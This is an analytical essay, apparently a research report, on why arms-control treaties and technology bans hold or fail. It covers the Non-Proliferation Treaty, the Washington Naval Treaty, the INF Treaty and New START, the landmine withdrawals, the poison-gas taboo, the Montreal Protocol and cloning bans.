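Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, based on its known characteristics, and compared members with non-members that had looked similar. As CSIS reports, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. Six of the thirteen earlier studies had also linked the treaty to less proliferation, and the rest found mixed results or no significant link.

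Fuhrmann and Lupu's method can match countries only on what researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to hide that intention. They calculated that hidden differences between countries would have to be quite large to reverse their result. That makes it the best statistical evidence that the treaty works, but differences that large are plausible here. Nuclear programmes are also secret and rare, so reclassifying a few of them could change the result.

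CSIS describes one way the treaty could restrain a country that does want a bomb. A government that regrets an earlier government's decision to join could leave only by expelling the inspectors, which would alert rivals long before a weapon was ready. North Korea accepted that risk, but it is the only country that has announced its withdrawal.

### Two views of selective enforcement

Critics argue that selective enforcement discredits the treaty. Countries without the bomb accepted a lower status partly because the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. If those five keep their arsenals and excuse their friends, everyone else has less reason to obey. Indian officials have long called the system "nuclear apartheid". In 2017, 122 countries voted for a new treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Libya's experience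 may also discourage compliance, because Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him in 2011.

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue instead that the treaty had to be both a fair bargain and a cartel run by the superpowers, though it is commonly described as one or the other. In their account, most countries preferred a world with few nuclear states and would go without the bomb if they expected others to do so. A few wanted the bomb regardless, and only the superpowers could stop them.

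A hypothetical example shows why both coercion and voluntary compliance matter. Forty countries can build a bomb, and the superpowers are willing to coerce at most five of them. If the other thirty-five comply by choice, the system works. If ten insist on building a bomb, at least five will succeed. Their neighbours may then start their own programmes, leaving too many countries to coerce.

The superpowers also had to cooperate, because if only one of them put pressure on its allies, the other could offer those allies help and protection. The Soviet Union did not interfere when the United States threatened South Korea and Taiwan, and it put some pressure on Romania. Coe and Vaynman find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the treaty or broke it. They conclude that the system greatly reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

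They trace this cooperation to the trouble that France and China had caused their allies after acquiring nuclear weapons. Nuti disagrees in Maddux's collection, giving more weight to Soviet fear of a West German bomb and to the superpowers' new ability to destroy each other. He also objects that the theory does not explain why the superpowers punished some countries and indulged others, or why they changed their treatment of the same country. This is a serious gap, because the theory shows why some coercion was necessary but not why Israel and Pakistan had to escape it.

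The record so far fits the second view better. No member left the treaty over India's exemption in 2008, which suggests that unfairness alone is not enough to destroy it. Resentment may still have done slower damage, for example by making members less willing to accept stricter inspections.

Great-power cooperation has weakened more visibly. China and Russia have agreed to supply nuclear technology to countries without an Additional Protocol, and Russia is building Egypt's first nuclear power plant. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the whole system. If Coe and Vaynman are right, a country that wants a bomb is now more likely to find a great power to protect it from punishment.

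## How arms treaties end

Most arms treaties let a party leave, so a government that no longer wants to obey one can often withdraw instead of breaking it. These treaties end in four main ways. A fixed term runs out, as New START's did in February 2026. A party withdraws after giving notice, as five European states recently did from the landmine ban. One party cheats until another leaves, which is how the United States says the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles ended in 2019. A rival outside the treaty grows so strong that a member decides the disadvantage of staying is too great. These causes often overlap, and the legal form of an exit may not show the reason for it.

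Arms treaties can end without having failed. In *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) classifies the outcomes of 37 agreements since 1918 and treats five as overtaken by events. One of them limited Italy's forces after the Second World War and lost its purpose once Italy had become an ally of the countries that imposed it.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships that they could barely afford. Japan's navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget. In February 1922 these three countries, France and Italy agreed to limit the total weight of their battleships and battlecruisers:

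| Country | Limit in tons | Share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the five powers stopped building battleships for ten years. Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American total. Japan accepted less, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

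Each government did its own monitoring, as Lippert notes. This was enough for battleships, whose construction was slow and conspicuous, but smaller violations were harder to spot. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, British dockyard staff found that it was well over its permitted weight.

The competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so the navies built many close to the maximum size. A conference in 1927 failed to close this gap because the United States and Britain could not agree on guns and numbers. Both based their demands partly on what they thought they would need against Japan. Ford (2021) concludes in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* that a threat from a third country helped prevent a deal between two friendly ones. In 1930 the United States,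 Britain and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936.

By 1934 many Japanese officers regarded the Washington Naval Treaty's 60 per cent ratio as a humiliation. That year Japan asked for the same limit as the United States and Britain, and they refused. The treaty ran until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. It walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and Italy, which was invading Ethiopia, refused to sign the resulting treaty. According to Ford, the remaining limits bound only countries that did not particularly fear each other.

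### What the naval limits saved

When the Washington conference opened, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the three largest navies scrap 66 ships, totalling almost 1.9 million tons. That figure overstates the saving, since many of the ships were old and would soon have been retired anyway. Congress might also have refused to pay for all the new ones. Some of the money saved on battleships was then spent on cruisers.

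Britain, the United States and Japan started building no battleships between the beginning of 1923 and the end of 1936, when the treaty expired. Britain began two the next day, 1 January 1937, and three more later that year. The United States began its first in sixteen years that October. In November Japan started the *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the treaty limit.

Battleship building jumped as soon as the treaty limits ended, partly because the existing ships were ageing and Germany was rearming. Some of the ships begun in 1937 were replacements that the treaty had postponed. Even so, three countries that had been about to start a battleship race saved money by going fourteen years without one.

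### The INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspections ended in 2001, but the ban had no end date.

From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond the permitted range, and later of deploying it. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania, which it said could fire banned cruise missiles. Because no inspectors were left, the dispute rested on American intelligence, most of it secret, and Russian denials. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August.

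Cheating alone does not explain the American decision. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the United States had stayed in treaties that the Soviet Union was violating. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet Union built a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and it negotiated the INF Treaty while the dispute was unresolved. Egel and Vaynman's other example, the SALT II agreement on long-range weapons, is weaker because the US Senate never ratified it and President Reagan stopped observing its limits in 1986, partly in response to Soviet violations.

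The ABM Treaty ended in 2002 because of countries outside it. President George W. Bush wanted to build defences against missiles from terrorists or "rogue states", but the treaty prevented this, as Finke recounts.

China may have mattered in a similar way to the end of the INF Treaty. China had never joined, and in 2017 the head of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 per cent of its land-based missile force would have violated the treaty. Russia had also complained about its neighbours' missiles, and in 2007 Russia and the United States jointly invited other countries to accept the same ban, but none did. But China's arsenal did not force the United States to leave, because the treaty allowed missiles on ships and aircraft, which the United States could have used to counter China.

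After the treaty ended, both former members tested or used missiles it had banned. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days later. Russia has fired its Oreshnik, an intermediate-range ballistic missile, at Ukraine several times, most recently in May 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). It is also building a base for the missile in Belarus.

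### New START expires

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to extend it in 2021, two days before it was due to expire.

Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending New START. Inspections had already stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but the United States could no longer properly check whether it did. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an official assessment that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

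In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied. In January he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. In Abu Dhabi, officials reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

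Supporters of the American decision argue that little of New START was left to save. Schneider (2026) writes in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* that Russia had already stopped carrying out the treaty, so the United States would have been restraining only itself. Schneider adds that the United States could soon face two nuclear equals, Russia and China. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, also objected that the treaty left out shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States.

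China's arsenal makes it harder for the United States and Russia to negotiate equal limits. Suppose China deploys 500 warheads, the United States wants as many as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as the United States. If Russia has 1,550, the United States wants 2,050. Russia then wants 2,050 too, which raises the American target to 2,550, so no pair of limits satisfies both. China still has far fewer warheads than either country. SIPRI estimates that it has about 620 in total, and that even 1,000 by 2030 would be only about a quarter of the current American or Russian stockpile. China gives this gap as its reason for refusing to negotiate limits.

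Six days after New START expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. The United States has made no such promise. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that DiNanno pointed to reserve warheads that the United States could deploy if the president ordered it. In March the head of US Strategic Command told senators that extra launchers at sea would be "very beneficial", according to Arms Control Today's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*.

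Russia and the United States could each deploy more warheads without building new missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia's SS-18 missiles carry only five warheads each, to stay within New START's limit, although they can hold ten. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster than the United States if a race began. SIPRI expects both countries' deployments to rise in the coming years. Without inspections or data exchanges, each country will find it harder to know when the other has passed the old limits.

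Talks have gone slowly. In September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman called them "long overdue", according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

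### Five states leave the landmine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to make, use, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, and Poland had destroyed its whole stockpile by 2016.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led its neighbours to reconsider. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving, and said that the threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, as Liang (2025), in *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, reports. Finland made a similar decision soon afterwards. Each state had to give six months' notice:

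| State | Notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, said the country needed every available means to defend itself and its allies, according to The Brussels Times' *Estonia and Lithuania withdraw from landmine treaty*. Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* reports that Finland planned to start training conscripts in 2026 to use landmines.

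*Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. More than a hundred Nobel laureates had signed an appeal in support of the ban. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) condemned the withdrawals as an unnecessary danger to civilians. The demining charity MAG acknowledged the countries' "legitimate fears" but urged them to keep following the treaty's principles. Civilians made up 85 per cent of recorded landmine casualties in 2023, according to an analysis on ReliefWeb. The analysis argues that the governments were mainly trying to show their determination and gained little military benefit.

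The five states had obeyed the ban for years and left openly when they judged that the threat had changed. But the threat alone does not explain their decision, since Norway also borders Russia and chose to stay.

The treaty also contains a rule that may have encouraged them to leave early. If a state is at war when its six-month notice period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters wanted the ban to apply in wartime, when armies are most tempted to use mines. A government that expects an invasion therefore has to complete its withdrawal while it is still at peace. Ukraine, which ratified the treaty in 2005, was already at war and could no longer do this. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for.

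### Easy exits and long notice

Under the general law of treaties, a state usually cannot leave an agreement that has no withdrawal clause unless the other parties consent. Governments are reluctant to bind themselves this way on weapons, so most arms treaties include a withdrawal clause.

| Treaty | Notice required | Reason required | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years | No | Japan |
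| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | Yes | North Korea, though many members dispute it |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | Yes | Nobody |
| ABM Treaty | Six months | Yes | United States |
| INF Treaty | Six months | Yes | United States |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Six months | Yes | Five European states |
| New START | Three months | Yes | Nobody, as it expired |
| 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons | Twelve months | Yes | Nobody |

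A short notice period makes a treaty safer to join. In an invented example, a government gains 10 a year from a limit, but each year there is a 10 per cent chance that a new threat will appear, after which the government loses 50 a year while it stays bound. The threat takes ten years to appear on average, so the government expects to gain 100 before then. With three months' notice, it loses 12.5 before it can leave, and the treaty is still well worth joining. With two years' notice, it loses 100, which wipes out the gain. If it could never leave, its losses would eventually exceed the gain, so it would refuse to sign.

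A short notice period makes a limit less valuable to the other parties. Suppose a country that leaves needs six months to build up its forces, and its rival needs a year from the notice to respond. If the country gives three months' notice and starts building when it expires, it will be ahead for three months. A year's notice would remove that advantage. The right period therefore depends on the weapon. Two years' notice was generous for battleships, which took at least three more years to build, but a country can load spare warheads onto existing missiles much faster.

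In a 2010 paper, Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau studied withdrawal clauses in 86 international agreements. Finke uses their data to show that the four-month notice period he suggests for an AI agreement would be at the 28th percentile, so most of the agreements required longer notice. The three-month periods in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and New START would rank even lower. Governments seem to want the fastest exits from some of the agreements where a sudden exit would be most dangerous, probably because being trapped in those agreements would also harm them most.

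Requiring a state to give a reason for leaving adds little protection. The usual wording lets a state leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", and the state itself decides whether they have. Other states can dispute the withdrawal, as they did after North Korea announced its own, but their objections do not bring it back into the treaty.

Treaties can also give members a way to respond to violations without withdrawing. The ABM Treaty set up a joint commission where the two sides could raise complaints, and later agreements between them copied it. Egel and Vaynman favour such arrangements because withdrawal destroys the whole agreement, and a new one takes years to negotiate. However, the INF Treaty also had a commission, and it failed to settle the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile.

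A treaty can also last because it requires little of its members. In a master's thesis, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, Budlong (2021) found that a lack of verification was one of the conditions associated with longer-lived agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention fits this pattern. No state has withdrawn from it, but the Soviet Union had no need to withdraw because it could break the treaty in secret.

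Finke examined how a treaty should end once it has done its job. The agreements he surveyed, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, set end dates or let members leave, but none defines the conditions under which its limits would no longer be needed. A date is easy to check but may arrive while the danger is as great as ever. It also gives everyone time to prepare for the day the limits end, as Britain's shipyards did for 1 January 1937. A condition based on the danger would be more useful, but members would have to agree on how to measure the danger, and any that profited from the limits would have a reason to insist that the condition had not been met.

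## Substitutes, low military value and stigma

Some bans hold with few inspectors and little punishment because hardly anyone wants to break them. The banned thing may have a good substitute, it may not be very useful, or people may be ashamed to use it. Armies had both practical and moral reasons to avoid poison gas, so historians still disagree about why the ban on it has mostly held. Ozone-destroying chemicals are a simpler case, because they were extremely useful until industry found replacements.

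### Telling the causes apart

Let U be what the banned thing is worth to its user, A what the best legal alternative is worth, and D the disgrace the user expects. The gain from evasion is then U − A, and breaking the ban pays when

U − A − D > p × F.

Suppose a gas shell is worth 100 to a general and an explosive shell is worth 95. Using gas gains the general only 5, so a slight risk of punishment is enough to deter it. If the explosive shell is worth 40, using gas gains 60, and only strong enforcement or great disgrace will prevent it.

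Different causes leave different evidence:

- Substitutes. Smuggling and requests for exemptions should be concentrated where no good replacement exists.
- Low value. People should neglect the thing even where it is legal or nobody is watching.
- Stigma. Some people should refuse to use it when it would help them and they could get away with it. Those who do use it should try to hide the fact.

These causes also strengthen each other. An army that is ashamed of a weapon will train with it less, which makes the weapon less useful. Governments lose little by condemning a weapon they have no plans to use, and a company that can sell a replacement has less reason to defend the old product.

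### Scharre and Lamberth's 44 cases

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster bombs. Its summary table has 44 entries. Twenty-nine attempts succeeded at least in part, six were short-lived or later collapsed, six failed outright, and three have unknown results.

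One argument is that states most want to ban a weapon when it seems horrible and has little military value. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that enemy troops were torturing soldiers caught with one. Popes condemned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, but it let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight, and armies were using it widely by the end of the twelfth century.

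Whether a ban can work then depends on several other factors:

- Clarity. "No gas" is easier to follow than a rule that allows bombing near cities but not of them. In August 1940 German bombers got lost and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides soon abandoned restraint.
- Verifiability. States need some way to see whether others comply, though they can often manage without formal inspections.
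- Number of countries. During the Cold War, many limits needed only the agreement of the United States and the Soviet Union.

The success rate means little, because the study gives no rule for which attempts to include. Several successes are bans on weapons in places where they had little military value, such as the Moon. The results also depend on how the table divides and rates cases. It counts the Hague bans on poison as a success and the 1899 ban on gas shells as a failure, although both applied in the First World War. It counts Tokugawa Japan's firearms restrictions as a success, although villagers kept their guns. It also rates the Mine Ban Treaty as generally successful, three years before five European members decided to leave.

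Hindsight also affects judgments of the factors. Someone who knows that armies gave up gas but kept bombers can easily conclude that gas was never worth much. Exceptions make the list hard to disprove. Scharre and Lamberth find that complicated rules usually fail, but they attribute the success of some complicated Cold War treaties to having few parties and limits that applied in peacetime. Five factors that can each be high or low give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which leaves little more than one case for each.

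A better test would rate each weapon using only documents written before anyone knew the result. This would be difficult because people at the time often misjudged new weapons. The delegates at The Hague in 1899 correctly expected gas and air attack to cause trouble, but they did not foresee that gas would be released from canisters or how hard it would be to defend cities against bombers.

### How governments came to ban gas

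The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas, which nobody had yet developed. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it would matter little. The ban applied only in wars between countries that had joined the declaration.

By 1914 all the great powers had small stocks of chemical weapons, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* (2013). French troops threw tear gas grenades that August, and Germany fired shells filled with irritants in October and the following January. None of these attacks achieved much. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 canisters and released 170 tons of chlorine, which killed or injured about 6,000 French troops. Germany argued that the declaration covered only projectiles, although it had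 already fired gas shells.

Gas was less decisive than its users had hoped. At Loos the wind blew British chlorine back over British trenches, and soldiers with good masks usually survived. Scharre and Lamberth put deaths from gas at about 90,000, less than 1 per cent of those killed in the war.

After the war, however, many people overestimated gas. Price and Tannenwald describe how chemical companies that wanted tariffs and army gas departments that wanted to survive exaggerated how powerful gas would become. Their campaign frightened the public and increased support for a ban. At the Washington conference of 1921–1922, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on its first use. France never ratified the resulting treaty, so it did not take effect, but it became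 the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

This history counts against the theory that governments banned gas because they knew it was useless. But they gave up little by accepting the ban. The protocol let them keep and develop chemical weapons, and many joined on condition that they could use gas if an enemy used it first.

### Why gas stayed off most battlefields in 1939–1945

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–1936, and many people expected gas attacks in the next major war. All the major powers entered the Second World War with chemical weapons. Japan used small amounts against China, which had none, and there were a few incidents in Poland. Otherwise, armies kept their gas in reserve. Germany murdered huge numbers of people in gas chambers, so its restraint on the battlefield did not come from a moral objection to poison.

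Historians usually give three reasons for the restraint: both sides threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and armies were not ready to use it. Scharre and Lamberth emphasise the threat of retaliation and the low military value of gas. In their view, each side expected gas to make the war more horrible without changing who won.

This explanation works less well for a country facing defeat. General Alan Brooke, who commanded Britain's home forces in 1940, later wrote that he had intended to spray mustard gas on the beaches if Germany invaded. Britain was evidently willing to use gas first in an emergency, so shame and fear of retaliation might not have stopped it.

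Germany had also developed sarin, a nerve agent far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* finds little or no solid evidence for the popular story that Hitler held back because he had been gassed as a soldier. The article suggests that gas would have contaminated ground that German troops were about to cross, which may explain the restraint in the early campaigns. From 1943, however, Germany was mostly retreating, and contaminated ground would have slowed its enemies. Fear of retaliation better explains the restraint in those later years, since Allied bombers could reach German cities and Hitler's advisers wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents too.

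The Pacific war offers some of the best evidence that stigma restrained the use of gas. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. Japan could have retaliated by using more gas against China, an American ally, so their claim that the United States had no retaliation to fear is too strong. American troops also had a substitute in flamethrowers and explosives, but many Americans died clearing the caves this way. It is hard to explain why the United States accepted those losses without giving some weight to its leaders' dislike of gas, which President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 not to use first.

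### Usefulness against taboo

Richard Price argues that a taboo against gas explains much of the restraint that others credit to deterrence. In the Second World War, both sides burned each other's cities even though each could retaliate. Price and Tannenwald argue that the threat of retaliation stopped gas attacks but not the burning of cities because decades of condemnation had set gas apart from other weapons. This condemnation also kept armies from adopting gas as a standard weapon, which helps explain why they were not ready to use it.

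Scharre and Lamberth's point about clarity is another possible explanation. A bomber aiming at a factory can hit houses by mistake, and the other side may think the attack was deliberate. An army is much less likely to use gas by accident, so a rule against all gas is easier to keep, even if no one finds gas shameful.

The record since 1918 partly supports both sides. Meselson (1990), in *Chemical Weapons and Anti-Chemical Protection*, notes that armies used gas in only a few of about 200 wars, while tanks, aircraft and machine guns became standard equipment. Price and Tannenwald cite wars, including Korea, Vietnam and Algeria, in which one side could have used gas without fear of a gas attack in return. But American troops used large amounts of tear gas in Vietnam, and the historian Christophe Lafaye has documented French use of toxic gas against fighters in Algerian caves.

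Most victims of gas since 1918 have had little protection and no gas of their own. This was true of Ethiopians in the 1930s, Kurdish civilians in Iraq in the 1980s and Syrian civilians after 2012. The blog post *Collections* (2020) describes Iraq's attacks, especially during its war with Iran in 1980–1988, as the largest burst of chemical warfare since the First World War. We would expect gas to be used mostly against people who couldn't respond in kind if commanders were weighing its usefulness against the risk of retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too.

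Price replies that even violators have treated gas as shameful. Italy claimed that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then said it supported the general rule against its use. Price says in an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement* that such denials helped strengthen the idea that using gas is abnormal.

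However, a government has practical reasons to deny using gas, such as avoiding sanctions or air strikes. Its denial shows that it expects others to object, but not that their objections would stop it from using gas. Usefulness and fear of retaliation best explain who has suffered gas attacks, while stigma better explains why so many armies that could have found uses for gas stopped preparing to use it.

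### The 1993 convention and Syria's hidden weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further than the Geneva Protocol by banning possession and requiring members to destroy their stocks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) says its inspectors stay at each destruction plant, watch the work in person and on closed-circuit television, and check the records. Shortly before the work ended, they had verified the destruction of 72,118 tons, according to VOA Africa. The United States destroyed the last declared weapon on 7 July 2023 in Kentucky (OPCW, 2023).

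This procedure covers only what governments declare. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near the Syrian capital. Syria then joined the convention to avert American air strikes. That October, Price argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo 2* (2013) that the attack was strengthening the taboo, because both sides in the civil war denied responsibility and much of the world condemned it.

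Syria's government was fighting for survival, and it kept some of its weapons and used gas again despite condemnation and its membership of the treaty. International investigators blamed its forces for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018. By October 2024, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times and inspectors still had 26 unresolved issues, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR).

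After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government opened sites to inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). By September it had confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 bombs (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW still doubts that a completely accurate declaration is possible (Arms Control Today, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

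Other cases are less settled. The OPCW has found tear gas in samples from Ukrainian trenches, and the convention bans its use as a weapon of war. The United States also accuses Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, but Russia denies this. In 2025 the United States concluded that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in 2024, and Euronews' *Investigation alleges chemical weapons use in Sudan* (2026) reports further allegations. Sudan's government denies the allegations.

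### How the Montreal Protocol replaced useful chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-flammable and almost non-toxic. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol, signed two years later, required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required rich countries to end almost all use by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010.

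CFCs were easy to replace in some uses. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers switched to other propellants. Many electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based products or skip the cleaning. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits from 1986 and expected to sell replacements.

Problems appeared where substitutes were poor. Governments exempted asthma inhalers from the CFC ban for years. In the mid-1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs into the United States, where owners of older cars needed them for air conditioning. We would expect this if good substitutes were much of the reason for compliance elsewhere.

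Many replacements cost more at first, so a country could still have gained by staying outside the treaty. The protocol therefore barred members from trading CFCs with non-members, and later from importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. In an invented example, a country saves 20 a year by continuing to use CFCs and earns 100 a year by exporting refrigerators. If members buy 10 per cent of those exports, the country loses 10 by staying out, and still gains 10 overall. If they buy half, it loses 50 and should join. The economist Scott Barrett considers these trade limits central to the treaty's success, because each new member gave the remaining countries another reason to join.

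Rich members also agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs. The resulting fund has since provided about $4 billion. After the agreement, China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

Almost every state has now joined the treaty, and the world has phased out about 98 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it covered, compared with 1990 levels. The illegal CFC-11 emissions discovered in 2018 were equal to only about 1 per cent of peak world CFC production. A 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

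Not all of this was due to the treaty. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts of the late 1980s were consistent with each country following its own interests. By contrast, a NASA-led simulation published in 2009 found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. Comparing the treaty with that scenario probably overstates its effect, since governments would have reacted as the damage grew. The treaty probably made the most difference in developing countries, where use was rising and it offered money and access to trade.

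Substitutes can also cause new harm. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the protocol's members agreed to reduce those too.

### Blinding lasers and human cloning

Governments sometimes ban a technology before anyone uses it widely. When they adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, such weapons were already feasible and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. No army is known to have fielded them in large numbers since.

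Scharre and Lamberth attribute this success partly to how little the protocol forbids. Armies may still use lasers to guide weapons, and "dazzlers" to blind people temporarily. In most fights, blinding a soldier for a few minutes is almost as useful as blinding them permanently, so complying with the ban required little restraint.

Human reproductive cloning means creating a baby with nearly the same genes as an existing person. Dozens of countries banned it after scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. The United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding, and the United States has no federal ban. Even so, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child.

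Few people have had a strong reason to try cloning a human. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and many cloned animals have died early or had serious defects. People who cannot conceive can usually use fertility treatment or donated eggs and sperm. A doctor who tried to clone a person would risk disgrace and, in many countries, prison. With so little demand, we can't tell how much the bans and the stigma have contributed to restraint.

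Gene editing offered a more useful goal, and there one scientist did break the taboo. In 2018 He Jiankui announced in China that he had edited the genes of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

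## How long bans last across many cases

To learn how long bans usually last, Kevin Kelly collected every large-scale ban on a technology that he could find from the past 1,000 years, and he reported on the roughly 40 he found in The Technium. He concluded that bans only postpone a technology, and that the delays have been getting shorter.

### Kelly's survey

Kelly counted official orders against specific technologies by nations, cultures or religious groups, but not those by individuals or small localities. A few lasted centuries, including a 200-year ban on silk reeling in Italy, but most were much shorter. He plotted the length of each ban against the year it began and found that later bans were shorter. He argues that a ban lasts about as long as a technology takes to become obsolete, and that technologies now become obsolete faster.

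Two of the three longest bans he names are doubtful. Japanese villagers kept their guns, and Chinese merchants sailed abroad during much of the Ming ban. Without those two cases, the decline in his chart would probably look less steep.

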